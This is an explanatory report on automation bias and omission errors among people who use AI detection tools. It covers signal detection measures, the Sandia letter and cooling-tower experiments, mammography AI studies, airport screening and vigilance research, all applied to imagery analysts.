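Researchers commonly ask analysts for an answer, show them the tool's output and ask again. If an analyst counts 20 vehicles in a depot, sees that the tool counted 30 and settles on 25, the analyst has moved halfway to the tool's count. For yes-or-no judgments, researchers count how often people switch answers, and distinguish switches that introduce a mistake from those that correct one. This method shows the tool's influence on one person in one case, which the other methods can only estimate from averages. But it suits commission errors better than omission errors, because everyone has to examine the image before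 seeing the output. It therefore cannot capture the analyst who sees no mark and never opens the image.

In another method, participants work with the tool from the start, and the researcher sorts their errors by whether the tool's output was a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. This shows when the overall error rate improves but performance on the tool's misses gets much worse, as in the cockpit experiment described earlier. The researcher has to know what every image contains, which is easy in a laboratory, but an agency usually knows this only for test images.

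Researchers often report how frequently people agree with wrong outputs. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, participants agreed with 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses. In the cockpit experiment, students agreed with 41% of the misses. The gauge participants had far more reason to keep watching than the cockpit students, because they knew their aid would miss failures, and it missed four out of five.

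Agreement with wrong outputs also needs to be compared with agreement when the tool is right. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's advice 74.6% of the time when it was sound and 68% of the time when it was wrong. The small difference suggests that they could barely tell good advice from bad, whereas the 68% alone would look like heavy over-trust.

Eye movements and search times show what people do before they answer. They can show that someone barely glanced at an unmarked image, even if it was empty and the answer was correct. However, a person can look at a camouflaged launcher and not recognise it. Pilots with the miss-prone aid in Wickens and colleagues' study spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots without an aid, but were no better at detection. A short search is also ambiguous, because an analyst with good reason to think an image is empty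 should spend less time on it. Most agencies will not track their analysts' eyes, but software that logs which images analysts open, and for how long, would give a cruder version of the same measure.

### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires are easy to administer and don't require knowing what the images contain. Some studies use them only once, at the end of the session. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had participants look for mines in sonar images with an automated target recognition system, and measured trust or confidence after each block of the task. Repeated ratings can show whether trust changes with the tool's false-alarm rate, whereas a single rating at the end combines the effects of everything that happened during the session.

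Stated trust predicts behaviour only loosely. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a correlation of 0.45 between rated trust and compliance, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in compliance (0.45² ≈ 0.20). People may follow a tool they distrust because they have no time to check, because a supervisor expects it, or because they trust themselves even less. They may also check a tool they trust because the procedure requires it. Asking analysts about the tool as a whole also cannot show whether they trust its alerts and its silence differently.

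Questionnaires are still useful for asking about habits associated with poor monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops one such questionnaire, cites earlier work in which people who reported more trust monitored less effectively. It also notes that researchers have often measured complacency by counting the errors that people overlooked or caught too late. Complacency measured this way cannot explain those errors, because the errors are the only evidence for it. Researchers need a separate record of how a person monitored before they can attribute a miss to complacency.

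### The omission effect

For surveillance tools, the most informative single number is how many more targets people overlook because the tool did not mark them. The omission effect is

omission effect = miss rate on unmarked targets with the tool − miss rate on the same targets without the tool

In the cockpit experiment, it was about 38 percentage points.

The comparison has to use the same targets because real tools tend to miss the harder ones. Suppose 100 images each show a launcher. In 80 of them the launcher is in the open, and analysts without a tool find 90% of those launchers. In the other 20 it is under netting, and they find 50%. Their overall miss rate is 18%. Now suppose a tool marks the 80 easy launchers and misses the 20 hard ones. Analysts who ignore the tool will still miss half the unmarked launchers. A researcher who compared that 50% with the overall 18% would report an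 effect of 32 percentage points when the true effect was zero.

Comparing a tool's misses with the average target can also make the omission effect look too small if the tool fails on things that any person would recognise, such as a familiar truck painted an unusual colour.

An experimenter can prevent this by choosing in advance which targets to leave unmarked. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, used simulated tool outputs on matched images for this reason. An agency can test its own tool by showing the same images to two groups of analysts, one with the tool's output and one without, and then switching which group gets the output for a new set of images. No analyst sees an image twice, and differences in skill between the groups cancel out.

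### Separating poor search from caution

A person can miss more targets because they search less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates the two causes using H, the share of images with a target in which the person reports one, and F, the share of empty images in which the person wrongly reports one. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, and 16% about −1.

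Discriminability, or d', is the person's ability to tell images with a target from images without one:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person demands before saying that a target is present:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d' of 0 means guessing, and 5 is almost perfect. A positive c means the person leans towards reporting nothing. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, d' was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid.

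A hypothetical analyst reads a set of images that are twice as hard to read as those gauges. The analyst first reads them without a tool, then, after forgetting them, reads them again with a tool that marked none of them. The two readings might give these results.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Tool silent | 0.55 | 0.04 | 1.88 | 0.81 |

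The miss rate rises from 20% to 45%, an omission effect of 25 points. Most of this increase comes from the analyst's more cautious criterion. If the analyst had searched as well as before and only become more cautious, with d' still at 2.12 and c at 0.81, the hit rate H would have been 0.60, which is a miss rate of 40%. The extra caution therefore accounts for about 20 of the 25 points, and the fall in d' for about five.

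The rise in c may be justified, because targets are rarer when a fairly accurate tool reports nothing, and a sensible analyst will demand more evidence before reporting one. The fall in d' is harder to defend, because the images contain the same information. It suggests that the analyst searched less thoroughly, perhaps by stopping early. That may still be a reasonable use of time if other work is waiting, but the analyst has learned less from each image.

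The fall in d' is only a hint, because the formulas assume that the evidence from empty images and from images with targets follows two normal curves of equal width. If the widths differ, a change in caution alone can alter the calculated d'. Small samples are an even bigger problem. If the analyst read 50 empty images, an F of 0.04 means two false alarms. A third false alarm would lower d' from 1.88 to 1.68, a change almost as large as the one the example is meant to show. A person who makes no false alarms has an infinite d' unless the researcher adjusts the score, which Dixon and colleagues did by counting half an error. A small fall in d' is therefore weak evidence unless the experiment uses many images or many people.

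### The ideal criterion after silence

To decide whether a rise in c is justified, researchers compare it with the criterion that would produce the fewest errors. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* gives the formula. If p is the chance that an image contains a target, given what the tool reported, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal criterion is

c\* = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d'

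In the earlier convoy example, a radio intercept and the tool's silence together left a 9.5% chance of a target, so about 95 of 1,000 such unmarked images would show a convoy. For an analyst with a d' of 2.12 on these images, the ideal criterion is 1.06. The hypothetical analyst can be compared with two alternatives.

| Reader | Convoys missed | False reports | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the unaided criterion (c = 0.22) | 19 | 90 | 109 |
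| Invented analyst (c = 0.81, lower d') | 43 | 36 | 79 |
| Ideal reader (c = 1.06) | 48 | 15 | 63 |

The ideal reader misses 50% of the convoys that the tool missed, while an analyst working without a tool misses 20%. This 30-point omission effect is larger than the invented analyst's, yet it involves no over-trust. An omission effect therefore cannot establish automation bias until it is compared with the effect an ideal reader would show.

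That depends heavily on the assumption that both errors are equally bad, which rarely holds in surveillance. Dropping the assumption means multiplying (1 − p) ÷ p by the harm of a false report divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a convoy is ten times as bad as a false report, the ideal criterion falls to about zero. The ideal reader then misses only 13 of the 95 convoys and raises about 136 false reports. By that standard, the invented analyst gave far too much weight to the tool's silence. An analyst with a criterion of 0.81 treats a miss as only about twice as bad as a false report.

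When targets are rare, the equal-cost formula sets a criterion too strict for any warning service to accept. In the earlier example, where 1 unmarked image in 942 showed activity, the formula's ideal criterion is about 3.2. A reader who adopted it would report fewer than 2% of the remaining targets, because staying silent is almost always correct. Before managers call their analysts over-trusting, they need to decide how many false reports they would accept to catch one more target.

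### How people compare with the ideal

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed that people who work with an aid use two criteria for deciding that a target is present, a lower one when the aid reports a target and a higher one when it does not. This contingent criterion model became the usual account of aided detection. Later experiments found that people shift their criteria in the right direction, but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this behaviour "sluggish".

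Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far people fall short. Across three experiments, 113 adults judged whether a square of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. They did this alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time, as they had been told. Bartlett and McCarley then calculated the d' that each person would have reached by following each of seven strategies, five of which are listed below.

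| Strategy | Predicted d' minus actual d' |
|---|---|
| Weigh one's own evidence and the aid's by how accurate each is | +0.97 to +1.06 |
| Use the ideal criterion after each of the aid's answers | +0.65 to +0.75 |
| Always follow whichever is more accurate, oneself or the aid | +0.24 to +0.37 |
| Follow the aid with a probability of 93% | +0.08 to +0.16 |
| Toss a coin whenever one disagrees with the aid | −0.23 to −0.31 |

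The aid raised accuracy from roughly 84% to 90%, but most participants would have done better by copying it every time. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed how strong its evidence was, with no measurable benefit to participants. After a "no" from the aid, participants' criterion was 0.50 to 0.77 below the ideal, so they still reported targets too readily. They were giving the aid's negative findings too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

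People did even worse on a task closer to security work. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in X-ray images of luggage, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the coin-toss strategy, and it stayed similar when the experimenters changed the frequency of knives or the timing of the aid's answer.

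Underuse of this kind does less harm when the aid is poor. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People used the 60% aid almost ideally, because ideal use meant nearly ignoring it, but they missed much more of the benefit available from the better aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, reached the same conclusion, stating in its subtitle that as aids become more useful, "operators use them less efficiently". If camouflage has cut a surveillance tool's sensitivity well below its test figure, an analyst who gives the tool's silence less weight than that figure warrants may be closer to the ideal than one who gives it exactly that weight.

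These findings seem to contradict the cockpit experiment, where students gave far too much weight to an aid's silence. The difference may be the effort required to look. Participants saw the dots on every trial and had to give an answer, so they always had their own impression to compare with the aid's. In the cockpit, students had to leave the joystick task to check a gauge, and many who missed an event may never have looked. An analyst with 470 unmarked images and little time is closer to the cockpit students. They might question the tool's result for an image that is already open but never question its silence about the images they don't open.

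## Targets that people miss when the tool does not mark them

An analyst who opens an unmarked image may still overlook what the tool missed. The fullest experiments on this problem come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Its researchers wanted to know how computer vision would affect the people who carry out nuclear safeguards, the international checks to confirm that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

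### A search for the letter T

Matzen and colleagues used a search task that is quick to learn. Participants saw 120 images, each with ten letters scattered over a cloudy grey background, and decided whether one of the letters was a T with a centred crossbar. The other letters were L-like shapes with the crossbar off centre. A T appeared in 72 of the images. Participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned two dollars. Like most analysts, they never learned which of their answers were wrong.

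In four of the five experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine learning tool had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves. They used matched images, so the unmarked Ts were no harder to see than the marked ones. They also told participants that the boxes might not always be accurate.

Experiment 1 measured baseline performance without boxes. Its 37 participants found about 74% of the Ts and correctly reported no T in about 90% of the images without one, taking roughly five seconds per image.

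In Experiment 2, 208 people used a tool that was right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the images. Its errors were split equally among misses, false alarms and combined errors, in which it marked an L and missed a T elsewhere in the image. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| What the tool did | No tool | 70% tool | 80% tool | 90% tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the T (hit) | 74% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
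| Left the T unmarked (miss) | 74% | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Marked an L and missed the T (combined error) | 74% | under 70% | under 70% | under 70% |
| Marked an L in an empty image (false alarm) | 90% | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Left an empty image unmarked (correct rejection) | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Even the worst tool, which was right half the time, raised accuracy across all images from 80% without a tool to 87%, and the best tool raised it to 97%. The gain came from the marked Ts, which people no longer had to search for. But people using a tool did worse on the Ts it missed than people who had no tool.

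Misses and false alarms differ mostly in how much work it takes to catch them. A participant can reject a false alarm by looking at the letter inside the box, but catching a miss means searching up to ten letters with nothing on the screen to show where to start or when to stop. Even so, participants with the 95% tool caught significantly fewer false alarms than those with the 50% tool, so some had stopped making even the easy check.

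At the end, participants estimated how often the tool had been right. Among those who had used the 50% tool, people who overestimated its accuracy had answered correctly 67% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly and 79% for those who underestimated it. All three groups scored 98.8% when the tool was right. The groups differed mainly on the unmarked Ts, because nearly everyone with this tool caught the false alarms.

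An inflated opinion of the tool may have led these people to search less. But they gave their estimates afterwards, so overlooking the tool's errors may instead have inflated their opinion of it. Matzen and colleagues offer both explanations in different parts of the paper. The two effects could reinforce each other among analysts, since every launcher they overlook in an unmarked image makes the tool seem more accurate than it is, which may lead them to search less.

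### Tools that make one kind of error

Experiment 3 had 587 participants, who used tools that differed in the kind of error they made. When all the errors were false alarms, participants answered correctly on 78% of them with the 70% tool, 74% with the 80% tool and 64% with the 90% tool. When all the errors were misses, the figures were 48%, 43% and 37%. The decline with better tools could be due to chance here, but the gap between misses and false alarms was not. Participants did not learn to look for an error even when it was the only kind their tool made.

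People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, which suggests that they hadn't properly checked the box. But people who overlooked an unmarked T took about as long as those who found one, so on average people seem to have searched the unmarked images, but often missed the T.

Combined errors seemed about as easy to overcome as false alarms, but participants only had to say whether a T was present, so anyone who trusted the wrong box still got the right answer. An analyst who made the same mistake would report a launcher in the wrong place and might never find the real one.

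Some false alarms may help keep people alert. With the 90% tool, participants found 44% of the unmarked Ts when two-thirds of its errors were false alarms, and 26% when two-thirds were misses. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but participants caught clearly more of the false alarms when these were more common. The pattern fits Dixon and colleagues' finding that false alarms can make people less likely to rely on a tool's silence, as well as less likely to comply with its alerts.

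### Instructions about where to look

Experiments 4 and 5 tested whether a few extra sentences of instruction would help. Both used the 70%, 80% and 90% tools from Experiment 2. The 303 participants in Experiment 4 were told which images mattered most, and the 300 in Experiment 5 were told which of the tool's errors to watch for. The table shows the share of unmarked Ts that each group found.

| Instruction | 70% tool | 80% tool | 90% tool |
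|---|---|---|---|
| Classify all images correctly | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a T matter most | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Images without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Watch for any error by the tool | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Watch for the tool's false alarms | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Watch for the tool's misses | 30% | 31% | 32% |

Instructions that stressed images without a T worked better than a general request to classify every image correctly. People who wanted to be sure that images with no box had no T searched them longer, and so found some of the Ts the tool had missed. A general warning about the tool's errors also worked better than the general request, but a specific warning about misses brought no clear benefit.

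For a surveillance team, this suggests asking analysts to take responsibility for each report of no activity, not just to watch for misses. But the effect was modest. Most of it came from the group with the 70% tool, which still missed half of the unmarked Ts.

### How much of this was over-trust

The omission effect, the rise in misses caused by the tool's failure to mark a target, was 22 percentage points with the 90% tool in Experiment 2. How much of that rise was justified can be calculated from the formula for the ideal criterion, which gives the share of unmarked Ts that a reader should find if misses and false reports are equally bad. Participants without a tool had a d' of about 1.9. Of the 48 unmarked images, 12 contained a T with the 70% tool and 4 with the 90% tool.

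| Tool | Unmarked images with a T | Unmarked Ts an ideal reader would find | Found in Experiment 2 | Found in Experiment 4, general request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 65% | 66% | 28% |
| 80% | 17% | 55% | 67% | 20% |
| 90% | 8% | 39% | 52% | 30% |

The people in Experiment 2 found at least as many unmarked Ts as this ideal reader would. By this standard they did not over-trust the tool, although the lack of a mark made them miss more Ts. All of them held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification for consistently good work, so they may have been better searchers than the people in Experiment 1. If so, the ideal figures for them should be higher.

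Experiment 4 did not require the qualification, and its participants fell well short of the ideal. Many may have been saving effort. Someone who copied the 90% tool without looking at the letters would have scored 93% overall, and the average participant in that condition scored 92%. Matzen and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 60%, which removed most of the careless people from the baseline experiment but could not remove those who copied a good tool. Comparing the 30% found here with the 74% baseline therefore exaggerates the effect of a missing mark on people who are trying.

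The researchers also consider low motivation a major limitation. An analyst looking for missile launchers has far more reason to search than someone who earns two dollars whatever the result. But an analyst may have to keep searching for a full shift rather than ten minutes.

### Cooling towers

Sandia's researchers repeated the test with pictures closer to safeguards work. Participants decided whether photographs of real structures contained a cooling tower of the broad, curved kind common at nuclear power plants. Windmills, smokestacks and steam plumes served as distractors. Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022) found in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* that the aid's effects differed between the safeguards task and the letter task, and concluded that developers need to test such tools in the setting where people will use them.

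The effect of false alarms differed most between the letter task and the cooling tower task. On the letter task, false alarms did harm only when the tool was very accurate. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that on the cooling tower task, false alarms from a tool that was 80% accurate lowered the accuracy of online participants. Most people can easily tell whether a box contains a T or an L, but someone who is unsure what a cooling tower looks like can't easily reject a box around a smokestack.

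Combined errors appeared to do less harm than they did on the letter task, probably again because of the scoring. A participant who mistook a boxed smokestack for a cooling tower would still be correct in answering that the picture contained one, because there was a real cooling tower elsewhere in it, so the tool could seem to have helped people it had misled.

The researchers then gave the same pictures to a small number of Sandia's own nuclear fuel cycle experts. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, a 2022 conference paper by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports that the tool's errors did not make these experts less accurate than they were without it. Their accuracy barely changed when the tool failed to mark a tower. Correct outputs still helped them, even on pictures with no towers, where the tool marked nothing. Online novices gained most when the tool was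 right, but its misses and false alarms made them less accurate.

This is the most encouraging result in the Sandia work for employers of trained analysts, but it comes from a case study with so few experts that a moderate omission effect could have failed to show up clearly. A cooling tower is also easy for a nuclear expert to recognise. Gastelum and colleagues warn that safeguards specialists sometimes have to assess unfamiliar equipment and may then behave more like novices. An imagery analyst who knows every launcher in an army's inventory would face the same difficulty when a new model appears.

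The group's summaries of the letter task also conflict. The slides for the 2022 conference presentation state that incorrect outputs did not hurt performance, whereas the 2024 paper reports that people did worse on the tool's misses than people without a tool. The slides' chart may hide this effect because it combines the different errors on images with a target. With an 80% tool, performance on misses alone fell only from 74% to 67%, and accidental right answers on the combined errors would have made the drop smaller.

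### Unmarked cancers

Radiologists have faced the problem of unmarked targets for much longer than imagery analysts. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues found that when software failed to mark cancers on mammograms, readers using its prompts caught fewer of them than a separate group reading without prompts. Matzen and colleagues cite later experiments by Drew, Kunar and their co-workers that showed the same pattern. Accurate marks improved detection, but viewers were very likely to miss an unmarked cancer. Kunar and Watson (2023) found that warning people about this risk made little difference, but telling them not to use the marks at all helped.

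Much of that work concerns older software, and its figures should not be applied to current tools. But *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study by University of Nottingham researchers, found a large omission effect among experienced readers using a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they judged the same 60 with the AI's prompts on the screen. Cameras tracked their eyes both times.

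The set contained 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found about ten of them (71%) without the AI and five or six (39%) with it. The same people read the same images both times, so differences in the cancers or the readers cannot explain the drop. It is close in size to the omission effect among the cockpit students, although these readers were professionals and had to examine every image.

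However, everyone in the experiment read without the AI first, so any change in the readers' habits between the two rounds would look like an effect of the tool. One result suggests that their habits may have changed. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, correct rejections rose from 21% to 39%. If readers had simply followed the prompts, they should have raised more false alarms on these images.

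Another explanation for this improvement is that a prompt with a low score could reassure a reader about a suspicious spot. The AI displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed prompts with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, but only two did with it. A low-scoring prompt may thus work partly as a negative finding, even though it puts a mark on the screen.

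The absence of an AI mark was also far more misleading in this test set than it would be in a clinic. The AI had cleared 20 of the 60 cases, and 14 of those had cancer. In the Swedish trial described earlier, radiologists found only one cancer in about 5,000 scans with low scores. A reader who trusted the AI's negative findings, a sensible habit in routine screening, would have been badly wrong in this experiment. The 32-point drop shows how strongly the absence of a mark can influence experts, but not how many cancers they would miss in routine use. Sánchez (2026) therefore classes the result as an early signal in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

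### Ratings that were too low or too high

Some tools give every image a rating, so a wrong rating can be reassuring or alarming. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

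Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81% to 25% among the moderately experienced and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced, so experience offered only partial protection.

These percentages combine suggested ratings that were too low with ones that were too high. A rating that is too low makes a suspicious mammogram seem less worrying than it is, much as the absence of a mark would. A rating that is too high is closer to a false alarm, and following it is a commission error. When ratings were too high, less experienced readers were clearly more biased. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports average scores on the researchers' measure of bias of 4 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers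 and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

Experience may not protect equally well against ratings that are too low. A radiologist who doubts a high rating can examine the supposed abnormality and see that nothing is wrong, but a low rating doesn't indicate anything to check. The suggestions in this study were also far less reliable than a commercial product's, and the readings affected no patients. The study is therefore only weak evidence of how often a current tool sways radiologists, though it is strong evidence that they can be swayed.

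### Explosives detectors at airports

Airport screeners' work is closer to that of surveillance analysts, because they look for things that people have hidden. Many now have automated detectors that mark possible explosives on X-ray images of cabin bags. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) tested 122 working screeners with detectors of different quality. The detectors helped little when screeners could find the explosives unaided, but a good detector helped a lot when they could not.

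The screeners were more willing to act on an alarm when a larger share of the alarms were true. When the detector raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were true, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets, and so missed explosives that the tool had marked. If an agency lowers a tool's threshold to catch more targets, the added false alarms may lead people to ignore the true ones. Hügli and colleagues advise giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are true. In the earlier shift of 500 images, 53% of the marks were true.

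Marks can also make people miss things that the tool was not designed to find. In a later experiment with screeners, some bags contained a gun or a knife while the explosives detector marked a different part of the image. Screeners missed more knives in those bags than when the detector made no misleading marks. They had no reason to treat an explosives alarm as information about knives, so the mark itself probably diverted their attention.

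Imagery analysts could run the same risk with a tool that marks vehicles. They might check each box, confirm that it contains an ordinary truck, and move on without noticing a new antenna on a nearby roof. The tool's developers would not count the missed antenna as an error by the tool, so its measured accuracy would not change.

### Why people overlook unmarked targets

Harder targets explain some misses in ordinary use, but not the omission effects in these experiments, because Matzen and colleagues matched their images and Taib and colleagues compared the same cancers with and without AI. Difficulty still affects how many targets people miss without the tool. Readers in Nottingham missed 29% of the unmarked cancers even without the AI, so removing its influence would not have brought detection close to 100%.

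People also search less when the tool offers an easy answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. In the letter task, people whose instructions led them to search the unmarked images longer also found more Ts. But reduced effort cannot fully explain the misses, because participants who missed the T had often searched the unmarked image as long as those who found it.

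The eye movements recorded in Nottingham suggest the same thing. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a fall of about 6%, while their detection of those cancers fell by almost half. The lost fixations could matter if they would have landed on the cancer, but it seems more likely that readers often saw the suspicious area and judged it harmless.

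The letter task also supports the explanation that people with the tool use a stricter criterion for reporting a target. With the tool, participants missed more unmarked Ts but made almost no false reports on unmarked empty images, whereas people without a tool made false reports on about 10% of empty images. If "almost no" means 2%, participants with the 90% tool in Experiment 2 would have had a d' of about 2.1 on unmarked images, slightly above the 1.9 of people without a tool. Greater caution alone could therefore have caused the whole drop in detection. The comparison is rough because the two experiments recruited different people.

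The best evidence for diverted attention comes from cases where the tool marked the wrong place. *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier Sandia experiment with the letters. Participants found 75% of the Ts when the tool marked nothing, about the same as the 74% they found without the tool. When the tool marked an L instead, they answered correctly only 68% of the time. Trusting the wrong box would have produced the right answer, so these participants must often have rejected the L and then failed to find the T. Checking the box may have used up some of the effort they would otherwise have put into the search.

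The same experiment shows that a tool's failure to mark a target does not always make people more likely to miss it. Participants saw the tool's findings in several formats, not just boxes, which may partly explain why the result differs from that of the 2024 paper.

Correct marks also affect where radiologists look, and this usually helps. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked 12 breast radiologists from ten institutions. According to the RSNA (2025) press release, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. The time spent on those areas helps if the cancer is there, but it leaves less time for the rest of the breast.

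These explanations call for different remedies. If analysts see a faint launcher and dismiss it because the tool did not mark it, more time per image will not help much, but a lower standard for reporting might. If they stop searching too soon, they need more time or a procedure that makes them cover the whole image. If the marks draw their attention to the wrong place, the display needs to change. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, proposed softer highlighting in place of boxes, partly because experts tend to reject boxes.

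Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting tools to miss fewer targets, even if that means more false alarms. The Nottingham researchers also want fewer misses but, as AuntMinnie reports, without more prompts. Readers in their study took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. On a shift with 500 images, extra seconds spent on marked images would leave less time for the rest.

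### Evidence from people in similar jobs

Professionals doing realistic work may be less easily misled than online participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found signs of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker effects than the other six. The ten readers in Nottingham are a strong exception, perhaps because their test concentrated on what the AI had missed, while many other experiments test wrong advice.

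*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But because participants first answered without the AI, this study also could not show whether they would have searched less if the tool had marked nothing.

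Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 replication of the Sandia experiments with working imagery analysts. The closest test of national security staff is *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023), which studied derivative classifiers, the employees who decide whether a document contains classified information. Suggestions from an automated tool could improve their decisions when accurate and worsen them when wrong. With an interactive version of the tool, they were more confident when they followed a wrong suggestion than when they correctly overruled one. If imagery analysts are the same, a supervisor could not identify doubtful reports of no activity by asking analysts how sure they were.

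## How vigilance falls when nothing is reported

Sandia's letter searches took participants only about ten minutes, and the tool put a box on more than half of their images. An analyst may work for months with a tool that hardly ever reports anything. Three effects could make that analyst more likely to miss a target, and people often treat all three as lost vigilance.

| Effect | What brings it on | Can it occur without a tool? |
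|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | Yes |
| Low-prevalence effect | Targets that rarely appear | Yes |
| Automation complacency | A tool that seems dependable, usually alongside other work | No |

A manager who confuses the effects of fatigue with the effects of rare targets may choose the wrong remedy. A rest break can restore a tired watcher's attention, but it does not make targets more common.

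### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his "Clock Test" of 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press chapter, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

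Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. By 1977, most experiments suggested that people adopted a stricter criterion, demanding more evidence before reporting a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that people's ability to tell signals from non-signals often fell too. The review also suggests that people may stop attending for part of the watch. They would then report no signals, real or false, which in the statistics would look much like greater caution combined with poorer discrimination.

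These findings apply to some analysts more than others, depending on what they watch. The pointer's double step was over in a moment, as a figure crossing a live video feed might be, but a satellite image stays on the screen until someone closes it. Donald Broadbent, one of the field's founders, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when the signals persist. In some experiments with complicated displays, where people monitored 6 to 36 sources, detection also declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

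### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that making targets rare causes people to miss more of them, even when the image stays in view. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. The usual explanation, set out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that after many empty images people inspect less of each one before answering "absent". People also answer "absent" out of haste, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that they correct many of these misses when given the chance.

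Radiologists miss more cancers in their ordinary work when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed only 12%. The study is unusually relevant to analysts because it tested experts who believed they were doing their normal job.

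The effect does not always occur. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the lesions were fairly easy to spot.

One kind of target can also be rare while targets in general are common. Researchers at Duke University analysed more than 20 million searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. Thirty of the 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff told Medical Xpress (2013) that a general loss of vigilance could not explain the result, because half of all the bags contained something forbidden. Similarly, an analyst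 who finds supply trucks every day could be out of practice at spotting a launcher.
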